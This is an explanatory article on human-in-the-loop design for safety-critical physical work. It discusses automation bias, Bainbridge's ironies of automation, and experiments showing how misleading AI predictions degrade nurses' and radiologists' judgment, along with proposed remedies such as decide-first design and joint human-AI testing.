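# Human-in-the-loop design for safety-critical physical work, and where the worker should decide

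## What it means for the worker to decide

Human-in-the-loop design arranges an automated system so that a person must approve, or can refuse, the system's proposals before they take effect. It is the usual safeguard where artificial intelligence (AI) advises people who do dangerous or delicate work with their hands: nurses, endoscopists (doctors who examine the gut with a camera on a flexible tube), police officers, railway track inspectors, maintenance technicians, drivers and pilots. Each of these jobs involves a judgment that determines what physically happens to the patient, the suspect, the track, the machine or the vehicle. Human-in-the-loop design is meant to leave that judgment with someone who can notice when the system is wrong. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, were arguing about whether the judgment stays with that person in practice long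 before the present generation of AI.

In an invented case, a lift technician arrives at an office block for a routine visit. Her tablet collects readings from the lift's controller, and software uses them to rate the brake as sound and recommend returning the lift to service. But the machine room smells of burning, and the smell is strongest at the brake. Springs clamp a lift brake shut, and an electromagnet holds it open while the car moves, so a burnt smell may mean that a lining is dragging on the drum. It may also come from an old motor and some dust. The software has no sensor for smell, but the technician can smell the burning and has a torch and gauges to check the brake. She also has four more visits to make before five o'clock.

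If the brake is failing and she follows the tablet, she makes a commission error, which means she does the wrong thing because the system advised it. She makes an omission error if she misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the tablet might show no brake item that day, so she never goes near the brake and never smells anything. Both errors stem from automation bias, the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than the other evidence warrants. Following a good system is not bias, and a technician who trusted every odd smell over every green verdict would take a lot of healthy lifts out of service. The opposite error is under-reliance, which means ignoring correct advice, often after many false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley, who sorted people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse, counted over-reliance as misuse. They also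 found that individuals differ so much that it is hard to predict who will rely on a machine and when.

Much of the early research on these errors concerned cockpits. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka described an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They tracked a target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button at each waypoint on a map. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this half that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges never were. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average.

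They did this even though they had no great faith in the aid, estimating that it was right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94. So a warning that the system is fallible may do little by itself, at least for students at an artificial task (later experiments measured the effect in nurses). But the aid also improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for the others. An employer who looked only at the average would install the aid, and would get workers who did worse on the events for which they were needed.

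### Four places to put a person

"Human in the loop" covers several arrangements. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It describes four stages of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage heavily, lightly or not at all.

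In the lift, sensors gather the information, and the choice of sensors determines what the technician sees without effort. She is in the loop at this stage if she is free to go and look at what they leave out. Software then analyses the readings and replaces a column of figures with one word, "sound". To be in the loop here, she must be able to read the figures, compare them with what she has found herself and come to a different conclusion.

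When people think of the worker deciding, they probably have in mind the stage of choosing the action. The tablet shows a recommendation to return the lift to service, and the technician accepts or rejects it. If the designer also automates the last stage, the controller restarts the lift after thirty seconds unless she stops it. She is still in the loop because she can refuse, but she now has to act in time to keep the lift out of service.

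A procedure can therefore include a person at one stage and still give her little control over the decision. A worker who approves an action, but gets every fact about it from the system that proposed it, has no independent basis for judging it. Heavy automation of the last stage can be harmless when a person has done the earlier work, as when a technician decides to stop a lift and a relay stops it.

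### Knowing what is going on

To refuse well, a worker needs situation awareness, which is perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. Mica Endsley, who first formally defined the term in 1988, treats these as three levels, each building on the one before. The technician perceives a smell and a warm drum, understands that a lining is dragging, and anticipates that the lining will keep wearing and that the brake may not hold a full car at the end of the working day. A trainee might notice the smell without understanding what it means.

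A ready-made verdict can weaken the upper two levels while it improves the lowest. The tablet gives the technician more readings than she could take by hand, but its verdict gives her less reason to work out what they mean. *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a set of slides in the files of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, states that people cannot effectively overcome the limits of AI when they are out of the loop, because automation lowers their situation awareness and they take over badly. The slides add that AI biases its users' attention and decisions. If that is right, the human check is not independent of the AI it checks, and one cannot simply multiply their error rates to find how often both will fail.

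Some researchers distrust the concept of situation awareness because they consider its use circular. An investigator infers from an operator's bad response that the operator had lost situation awareness, then cites that loss to explain the response. Defenders answer that the concept is testable, because a measure of awareness can fail to predict how well people perform. The criticism does seem fair against any accident report that ends with "loss of situation awareness" as its finding. It is a weaker objection to using the concept to describe what a worker needs before she can sensibly say no.

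### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of how automation takes that knowledge away. It is mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and tries to remove him. The designer automates whatever he can and leaves the operator the tasks he could not think how to automate. In practice, the operator watches the automatic system and takes over when it fails.

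Taking over from automation requires skills that the operator has stopped practicing. Manual skill fades with disuse, especially the fine judgment of how much to adjust and when. A once-experienced operator who has since spent his time monitoring may make the process swing back and forth around its target, then struggle to tell whether the readings show a fault in the plant or his own clumsy correction. His knowledge of the process suffers too, since people build such knowledge by using it and seeing the results. He also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to get a feel for what the process was doing, whereas someone who must take over at once decides on minimal information. The operator must also do this when something has gone wrong, which is when the job demands more skill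 than usual. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Researchers have since looked for this kind of loss among endoscopists who work with AI.

Watching is no easier, since studies of vigilance have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms help, but someone must still notice when an alarm has failed. Automatic control can also hide a fault by correcting for it. On one China Airlines flight, an engine lost power and the autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, which concealed the problem from the crew. When the autopilot disengaged, the aircraft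 rolled right and dropped steeply.

Bainbridge called it an impossible task for a person to check a computer that makes decisions faster than he can, from more variables and by more exact criteria. He cannot verify in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, so he can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear why his judgment should prevail when the two disagree.

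She did not oppose automation. She cited experiments by Ephrath and Young in which people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator, and she concluded that help is best used when the workload is high. She recommended that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Where a person must follow the computer's decisions in detail, she thought the computer should use methods and a speed that the person can follow, even if this makes it somewhat less efficient. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

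*Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) argues that the warnings drawn from chemical plants in 1983 still apply to machine learning, and that AI brings new difficulties, including that people struggle to understand it and cannot easily see its limits. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues, more radically, that human factors engineers have never quite given up the outlook of Bainbridge's designer. It says the discipline tends to treat variation in how people work as a liability to eliminate or control, though few of its usual remedies would work without that variation. The technician who traces a smell to the brake is a small example, because sniffing for faults was not on any checklist.

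### Authority on paper and in fact

The lift company's manual gives the technician formal authority over every brake, meaning the right, on paper, to make or refuse the final decision. Effective authority is having the information, time, skill and protection needed to use that right. The human monitor Bainbridge described had formal authority but little effective authority.

The technician could lose her ability to decide in several ways without any change to the manual. The tablet might show the verdict but withhold the readings. The company might allow twelve minutes for a visit when inspecting the brake properly takes forty. She might have joined after the tablets came in and never have measured a brake lining. Or she might know that the last colleague who kept a lift out of service against a green verdict had to explain himself to the client and two levels of management. An override is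 a worker's refusal or reversal of a system's output, and an "override" button on the screen does not show that she can do either in practice.

Workers can also have more control in practice than they have on paper. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. The operators had the switch and evidently the confidence to use it against their managers' wishes. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, since knowing you can take over is very different from being responsible after you have lost the means to do so.

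### Work with the hands

The technician can check an AI's finding in a way that a clerk reviewing an AI's recommendation to refuse a loan cannot. The clerk reads the same file as the software, and although he can think harder about it, he has no physical object to examine. The technician can take off the cover, measure the lining and run a brake test. This is field verification, which means checking a system's finding against the physical object. But she has less time than the clerk, who can often wait until the next day, and her mistakes are more dangerous. A loan decision can be reopened later and will not injure the clerk. If the technician is wrong, the car may slide away from a landing with its doors open while someone is halfway through them, causing harm that cannot be undone, and she may be standing in the shaft herself.

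The difference partly answers Bainbridge. Control-room operators know the plant largely through instruments, so they have little evidence with which to challenge a computer that uses the same instruments. A worker beside the machine may have evidence that the software lacks. One fact that does not fit the software's answer is enough to justify a closer look, even if she cannot do the calculation better herself. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported that leading general-purpose AI systems still had trouble reasoning about physical space. That weakness may not last, but the worker's advantage does not depend on it, because even a model that reasons well cannot use a smell that no sensor has recorded.

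Not every physical job offers this advantage, and some leave no time to use it. How much a worker's approval is worth therefore depends on the answers to five questions:

1. Who has the physical evidence?
2. How much time is there?
3. Can the worker refuse, in fact as well as on paper?
4. What does each kind of error cost?
5. Who answers for the result?

Evidence is useful as a check only if the worker forms a view of it before the system's verdict influences her. In decide-first design, the worker therefore records a judgment before seeing the system's. The technician would enter her own finding on the brake before the tablet showed its verdict. This adds a little time to every visit, and it does not help a worker who has no evidence of her own.

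Bainbridge argued that the operator's role depends on how much time there is to respond. Where stopping is simple and inexpensive, the system should stop by itself. Where the process can wait several minutes while someone works out what is happening, a person can shut it down. In intermediate cases, practised reflexes may give the operator some time. But she saw no role for the operator in failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning. These need a reliable automatic response, and if nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. A lift is an easy case because a technician in doubt can leave it switched off, whereas an aircraft cannot simply be switched off in flight.

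Suppose that software watches 10,000 lifts, ten of which have a failing brake. It flags nine of the ten, but also one in every hundred of the sound ones, which adds about 100 false alerts. Only nine of the roughly 109 alerts are true. This share, about 8 per cent, is the system's positive predictive value, and it is low mainly because failing brakes are rare. A technician who answers these alerts will find a healthy brake about eleven times out of twelve, and she will probably begin to skip some.

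She would probably be wrong to skip the alerts. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is true, *M* how bad it is to ignore a true alert, and *F* how bad it is to act on a false one. Acting is better when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a failed brake is a thousand times as bad as a wasted visit, a visit is worthwhile even when only one alert in a thousand is true, and 8 per cent is far above that. But if acting on a false alert can injure somebody, *F* is much larger than the loss of an hour of a technician's time, and 8 per cent may be much too low to justify acting.

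The law is unsettled on who is responsible for harm. Bengio and colleagues point out that responsibility for harm from AI is spread over the developers of a model, the firms that build applications on it, the organisations that deploy it and the people who use it, and that harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice. But the technician is easy to identify, because her name is on the job sheet.

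Making a worker answerable for a decision may not make her more careful. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested a similar idea by having pilots who were used to cockpits with computer displays fly airline-style scenarios. Holding the pilots accountable made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who reported feeling accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation against other cues and less likely to commit errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, in the data, so it may be that careful pilots tend to feel accountable, rather than that feeling accountable makes pilots careful. In either case, a signature on a form is weak evidence that anyone checked. The pilots' accounts of how they had reached their decisions were not fully reliable either, because they were likely to "remember" cues that they had expected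 to see but that had not been there.

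## Experiments on nurses who are given an AI prediction

A nurse who monitors several patients for signs of sudden decline has a task much like the one Skitka gave her students. There are many readings, little happens for long stretches, and the aid is usually right. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment on how such an aid affects nurses' judgment. The three researchers, all systems engineers at Ohio State University, published the full results in *npj Digital Medicine*.

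The participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high ratings for emergency patients and low ratings for the others. The screen always showed the patient's basic details, vital signs and laboratory results, in charts meant to help people anticipate a change in the patient's condition.

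The experimenters tested four versions of this screen. In the first, the AI added nothing. In the second, it added a prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, given as a percentage and drawn as a solid red bar. In the third, it instead added annotations that highlighted data relevant to the patient's condition. The fourth had both the prediction and the annotations.

Participants performed 53 to 67 per cent better with AI than without it when the predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports a gain of 50 to 60 per cent and a loss of over 100 per cent.

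These results are mainly about students. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, but twelve licensed nurses are too few to show whether working nurses are better than students at resisting a bad prediction. However, most of the laboratory's earlier projects had 20 to 30 participants, so this experiment is large for the field.

### How performance can fall by more than 100 per cent

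The participants rated their concern, and a good rater separates the emergencies from the other patients. One natural measure of performance is therefore the average rating for emergencies minus the average rating for everyone else. This difference can fall by more than 100 per cent because it can become negative, unlike the share of cases judged correctly.

In an invented example, a nurse without AI rates emergencies 7 on average and other patients 4, a gap of 3. Good predictions widen the gap to 4.8, which is 60 per cent better. Misleading predictions lower her average for emergencies to 4.4 and raise her average for the others to 5. The gap is then −0.6, which is 3.6 lower than without AI, or 120 per cent worse. If it were exactly 100 per cent worse, the gap would be zero and her ratings would carry no information about who was in danger. When the gap is negative, she worries more about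 the wrong patients, and a colleague deciding whom to see first would do better to choose at random than to use her ratings.

Morey and colleagues do not give their formula in the essay, and other measures could also produce a figure above 100 per cent, such as an error score that more than doubled. But a reversal fits their remark that nurses consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies, and vice versa, when the predictions were misleading.

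The nurses made these mistakes on cases they could judge well alone. The algorithm did poorly on some cases that nurses without AI handled easily, though neither was consistently better. When nurses saw the algorithm's misleading predictions, they lost their advantage on the cases where it needed correcting.

### Why the annotations did not help

Adding annotations to a prediction made no significant difference. Performance still fell sharply when the highlighted data did not support the prediction, although the annotations should have helped participants see the mismatch. Rayo said that the red bar "swept everything else away".

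The bar's format suited the task better than the annotations' did. The experimenters asked participants how worried they were, and the bar showed an answer on a scale that converts easily into a rating. An annotation only indicates that a heart rate or blood result deserves attention, so the nurse must still work out how much it matters. In terms of the four stages of automation, the annotations help with analysis and the prediction nearly completes it. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately.

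The AI also generated the annotations, so they were not an independent check on its predictions. Annotations shown without a prediction affected participants in a similar way to predictions, but less strongly. Highlighting some data draws attention away from the rest, and when the AI's prediction is wrong, it may also highlight the wrong data.

Follow-on analyses by Morey and colleagues suggest that participants could not reliably recognise which predictions were right. The researchers do not think the participants were lazy or had consciously left the decision to the AI. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes over-reliance as typically unintentional. If so, telling nurses to stay alert will not help much, since they already believe they are using their own judgment.

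### Judging a patient from a screen

The task simulated remote monitoring, so participants could not touch the patient, look at her or ask her how she felt. This put the nurses in roughly the same position as the clerk with the loan file, who has no evidence beyond what the software has.

A nurse at the bedside has more information than the participants in Ohio had. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, nurses often recognise subtle signs of decline, such as a change in pallor or a small change in mental state. A nurse who sees that a "low risk" patient has turned grey has a reason to doubt the prediction, though she also needs the authority to act on that doubt. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education in the era of generative AI, reports that users defer more to an algorithm as its output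 becomes harder to corroborate. The experiment may therefore overstate how much a misleading prediction would affect a bedside nurse's judgement.

It could also understate the problem. A nurse who sees a "low risk" rating may never go to the bedside. Morey and colleagues describe a hypothetical nurse on an understaffed night shift who moves on to other patients because the dashboard shows no concern about one whose heart rate has been climbing for hours. People who use a prediction to decide where to look can miss the evidence that would contradict it.

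An early-warning system called CONCERN produces hourly risk scores from records of how often and when nurses check on each patient, on the theory that nurses check more on patients they are worried about. AMIA, the American Medical Informatics Association, reports that the system cut the risk of death by 35.6 per cent in a study across two large health systems. This is good evidence that a risk score can help real patients. A tool can save many lives on average and still mislead nurses badly in the cases it gets wrong, so this result is consistent with the Ohio experiment.

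### Wrong suggestions about mammograms

Students might be easy to mislead, but Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested 27 radiologists at three levels of experience. The radiologists assigned each of 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) to a category in BI-RADS, a standard system for describing findings that helps doctors choose the next step. Beside each image they saw a category that they believed came from an AI system. This category was correct for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

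In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7 per cent of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists scored 81.3 and 24.8 per cent, and very experienced ones 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Experience helped a good deal when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced group, which had only five members, was then wrong more often than right.

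Every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment has no unaided baseline. These figures therefore don't show a fall from what the radiologists could do alone, or how many of the errors the suggestions caused. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated, that its error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The effect of wrong advice also may not be specific to AI. Sánchez describes another experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert.

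A more recent study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), includes the missing baseline. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 cases unaided. Six weeks later they examined the same cases with a commercial AI product that marked suspicious areas. The AI had missed 14 of the cancers in the set, and on those the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 per cent to 39. These were omission errors, in which the AI made no mark and the readers passed over cancers they had been able to find before. Eye-tracking showed slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases, 0.44 against 0.47.

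The AI's false alarms did no such damage. On the 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39 per cent with AI, up from 21 per cent without it. This is surprising if people simply do what a machine suggests. An example in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026), from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, may explain it. Six of ten readers marked something suspicious on a normal mammogram when working alone. With AI, only two did, although the AI had put three marks on it, scored at 35, 35 and 10 per cent suspicion. Perhaps the low scores reassured the readers, in which case they were still following the AI.

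The unaided round always came first in this study, so some of the change could come from seeing the cases twice. The researchers had also filled the set with hard cases, and the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers, which would be unacceptable in a real screening programme. Sánchez's review includes a Swedish trial in which hard cases appeared at realistic rates. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading or reading with AI support. With AI support, readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44 per cent less reading. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. A radiologist who is bad at catching the AI's mistakes can still find more cancers with the AI if those mistakes are rare enough.

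### Do explanations help people reject bad advice?

Dratsch suggested that showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons, or making them feel accountable might reduce the bias. The Ohio result makes the first idea look less promising, because the red bar already showed a probability. People have been more hopeful about explanations, since a worker who can follow the system's reasoning might see where it goes wrong.

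*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group had no AI. The others saw one of three outputs from OpenAI's language model GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the control group and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

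The data from Spitzer and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it gave its reasoning and 75 per cent when it did not, so the radiologists who saw its reasoning also had better advice. Reasoning still showed a benefit in a regression that adjusted for this difference. But it had no significant effect when the researchers kept only the cases in which the model was right in every format or wrong in every format.

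The radiologists' responses to wrong diagnoses bear more directly on the safeguard. They followed 30.4 per cent of wrong diagnoses when they saw step-by-step reasoning, and between 25 and 31 per cent when they saw no real explanation, so the reasoning did not make them noticeably better at rejecting errors. They did worse with the list of five, following the first item between 63 and 80 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Each format included only a few wrong diagnoses, so these percentages are rough.

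Highlighting evidence did little better in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, a small study by Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026). The software underlined relevant behaviours in a child's records and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees always gave the wrong diagnosis, while fully trained clinicians gave the right one two-thirds of the time. Only about ten decisions involved a wrong suggestion, so this difference is weak evidence. Clinicians were confident whether the software was right or wrong.

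Sánchez offers a reason for such results. Many explanations are approximations that a separate procedure computes after the prediction, and they do not reproduce how the model reached it. Such an explanation can make an output more persuasive without helping anyone tell whether it is correct. Even an accurate explanation helps catch errors only if the worker can check it against something. A technician told that a brake lining is worn can measure it, but the participants in Ohio could only look at the same chart again.

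### Deciding before the AI does

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, including decide-first design. They asked 199 people recruited online to choose ingredient substitutions that would lower the carbohydrates in a meal. Some participants had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, compared with showing only the suggestion and an explanation. People still followed some wrong suggestions, and they tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

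The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Ibrahim and colleagues, citing this experiment, note that people with less of it are more likely to over-rely on AI. A decide-first rule may therefore help least the workers who are most likely to over-rely on AI. The experiment also provides little direct evidence about nurses, because the participants were not experts and nobody's health depended on the choice of ingredient.

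*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar sequence with 40 radiographers and 54 radiography students. Participants first judged whether X-rays of arms and hands showed anything wrong. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that influenced the AI's diagnosis, and later the diagnosis itself with a percentage for its confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback improved accuracy except when the AI was wrong and, among students, when the X-ray was abnormal. Because everyone answered before seeing the feedback, the study cannot show how much worse people would have done if they had seen it first. It does show that answering first doesn't guarantee a good final answer.

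Having nurses record their own judgment before they see the AI's prediction is also difficult on a busy ward. A nurse can do this for one patient, but not easily for thirty patients every hour, and the hospital may have bought the software so that she wouldn't have to look at all thirty. If an alert is what first brings a patient to her attention, she has no earlier judgment to record. It might be more workable to ask for a first judgment on every patient she visits anyway, and on a random sample of those the system rates as safe.

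Recording nurses' judgments before they see the AI's prediction would also show how accurate nurses are without the AI, how often they change their minds, and whether the changes are improvements. If a hospital collects only final decisions, it cannot tell whether a nurse who gave the same answer as the AI reached it independently or copied it.

### Training and planted errors

A course on AI may not protect people who know their own profession well from errors in an AI's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, run from June to August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. For one group, ChatGPT's advice contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in half of the cases,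 while the other group received error-free advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the group with the flawed advice scored significantly lower. Sánchez points out that the trial had no comparison group of untrained physicians. The course might have helped somewhat, but it did not fully protect the physicians from the errors.

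Knowledge of the work itself looks more promising. In Dratsch's study, wrong suggestions affected more experienced radiologists less. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 residents read written breast-imaging cases, and the more advanced trainees had about a tenth of the odds of automation bias that the less advanced ones had, though the sample was very small. The pattern still makes sense, because a radiologist who can see that a shadow is harmless can reject a wrong suggestion without knowing when AI tends to fail.

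Another approach is to plant errors in practice sessions, so that workers receive bad advice during training and find out afterwards that it was bad. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), with 24 people who diagnosed faults in a simulated process plant. Participants who had experienced failures of the aid in training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. Dratsch's experiment instead started by giving radiologists ten correct suggestions in a row, which established the system's credibility before the errors began. A vendor's demonstration probably does much the same.

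Planted errors would have to resemble the AI's real errors, because crude ones would teach nurses to catch only crude mistakes. Too many planted errors of any kind could lead nurses to rely on the AI too little. A hospital would also need to know in advance which of its patients' cases the AI gets wrong, and often it doesn't.

### When the pair does better than either alone

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were mainly in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as text, showed gains. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at a task, and to do worse than the AI alone when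 the AI was better. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence did not significantly change how well the combination did.

This fits the Ohio finding that participants could not tell good predictions from bad ones. A person can improve on a more accurate AI only by overruling it when it is wrong, and wrongly overruling it makes the results worse. In a trial in Sánchez's review, physicians scored a median of 76 per cent on difficult written cases with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

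The same calculation can be done with Dratsch's results. The suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 test mammograms, or 70 per cent. Weighting each group's accuracy with right and wrong suggestions by how often each occurred gives overall scores of about 62 per cent for the inexperienced radiologists, 64 for the moderately experienced and 71 for the very experienced. The inexperienced and moderately experienced groups would therefore have scored higher by copying every suggestion.

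Vaccaro and colleagues' comparison of the human-AI team with whichever partner does better on its own matters when someone proposes to let the AI decide. A hospital deciding whether to give nurses a prediction needs to compare how nurses perform with the AI and without it. The AI's accuracy alone is not enough to make that comparison.

An invented example shows how the calculation goes. A nurse at a monitoring desk judges patients correctly 80 per cent of the time when she works alone. With an AI prediction, she is right 90 per cent of the time when the AI is right and 45 per cent of the time when it is wrong. If *a* is the share of cases that the AI gets right, her accuracy with the AI is

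0.90*a* + 0.45(1 − *a*) = 0.45 + 0.45*a*.

This exceeds 0.80 only if *a* is greater than 0.35/0.45, or about 78 per cent. The threshold is high because a wrong prediction lowers her accuracy by 35 percentage points and a right one raises it by only 10, so it takes three and a half right predictions to offset each wrong one.

An AI that is right 75 per cent of the time would therefore make her less accurate, even though it is nearly as accurate as she is. Once the AI is right in more than about 82 per cent of cases, it is more accurate alone than with her. The pair is more accurate than either alone only when the AI is right in between 78 and 82 per cent of cases, and never by more than one percentage point. She could widen this range by getting better at spotting the AI's errors. If she were right 70 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong, the AI would need to be right in only half of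 all cases to help her.

The 78 per cent figure assumes that, working alone, she would do equally well on the cases the AI gets right and those it gets wrong. In Ohio the algorithm failed on some cases that nurses found easy. If she would get 95 per cent of the AI's failures right by herself, a wrong prediction lowers her accuracy by 50 points instead of 35, and the AI must be right 83 per cent of the time. If the AI fails only where she is also close to guessing, its errors barely lower her accuracy, and the share of cases it must get right drops steeply.

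Some errors are also worse than others, and this can matter far more than accuracy. Suppose that missing an emergency is 20 times as bad as calling a doctor to a stable patient. The table compares two cases. In one, the AI helps the nurse avoid needless calls, but its errors lead her to miss emergencies. In the other, it helps her catch emergencies, but its errors lead her to make needless calls.

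| Invented case | Benefit when the AI is right | Harm when the AI is wrong | Share the AI must get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse is 80% accurate alone on all cases | 10 | 35 | 78% |
| Nurse is 95% accurate alone where the AI fails | 10 | 50 | 83% |
| Nurse is 50% accurate alone where the AI fails | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| AI prevents needless calls but causes missed emergencies | 10 | 35 × 20 = 700 | 99% |
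| AI prevents missed emergencies but causes needless calls | 10 × 20 = 200 | 35 | 15% |

In each row, the threshold is the harm divided by the sum of the harm and the benefit. The last two rows describe the same nurse with equally accurate AI systems, but one system must be almost perfect to be worth having, while the other could be worth having even if it were wrong most of the time. If it were wrong that often, she would probably ignore it, and the 90 and 45 per cent figures would no longer hold. Overall accuracy can completely hide this difference. On a ward where 2 per cent of patients deteriorate, a program that labels every patient stable is right 98 per cent of the time but misses every emergency.

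### Testing people and AI together

A laboratory test of the AI can measure only one of the numbers in this calculation, the share of cases that it gets right. The others describe what nurses do with and without its output. Since 2020, Morey and colleagues have been developing a method for measuring these, which they call Joint Activity Testing. Testers choose some cases that the AI handles well, some that it fails on and some in between, and have people from the relevant profession work through them with and without the AI. They report human performance separately for strong, mediocre and poor AI output. Averaging the results would hide the failures, as the overall score did in Skitka's experiment.

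Morey and colleagues say that testing with people is currently the only reliable way to predict the effects of such tools in use. They have an interest in the method, since they invented this version and are building software to support it. They also concede that it is slower and more expensive than automated tests of an algorithm, but it is difficult to see where else a hospital would get the figures. Each AI tool they tested had looked impressive in isolation, which put organisations under pressure to deploy it, and each joint test then revealed significant weaknesses.

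Morey and colleagues warn against relying on patches that correct the AI on the kinds of case it failed in testing, because no set of test cases covers everything that happens on a ward and a patch can introduce faults of its own. They want machines to show people where the machine's model of the situation differs from reality, even when the machine has not detected the difference. This is hard to do, and a red bar with a percentage does not do it. One modest step would be to display the age of each reading and list what the system cannot sense, so that a nurse can see that "low risk" is based on a four-hour-old blood test and takes no account of the colour of the patient's skin.

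## Nurses' power to override AI on the ward

Participants in the Ohio experiment could disagree with the AI by entering a different number. A nurse on a ward who disagrees with it may have to refuse an instruction from a senior colleague, find a doctor who will listen, and write down her reasons while other patients wait. Hospitals generally say their nurses are free to override the AI, but many nurses say they are not.

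In November 2026 the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre critical of the AI industry, published *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a long account of the nurses' side. It begins with Susan, a fictional nurse who is a composite of what real nurses reported. She is working a shift she had asked not to work, having found nobody all week who could override the scheduling software. By morning she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI, including one whose summaries and orders she has to check for errors.

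El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026) describes the research behind the account. The researchers held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses from six American states, then a workshop with about 60 nurses. All belonged to National Nurses United, a union that has criticised hospitals' use of AI. The research is evidence that nurses have these experiences, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell how common the experiences are.

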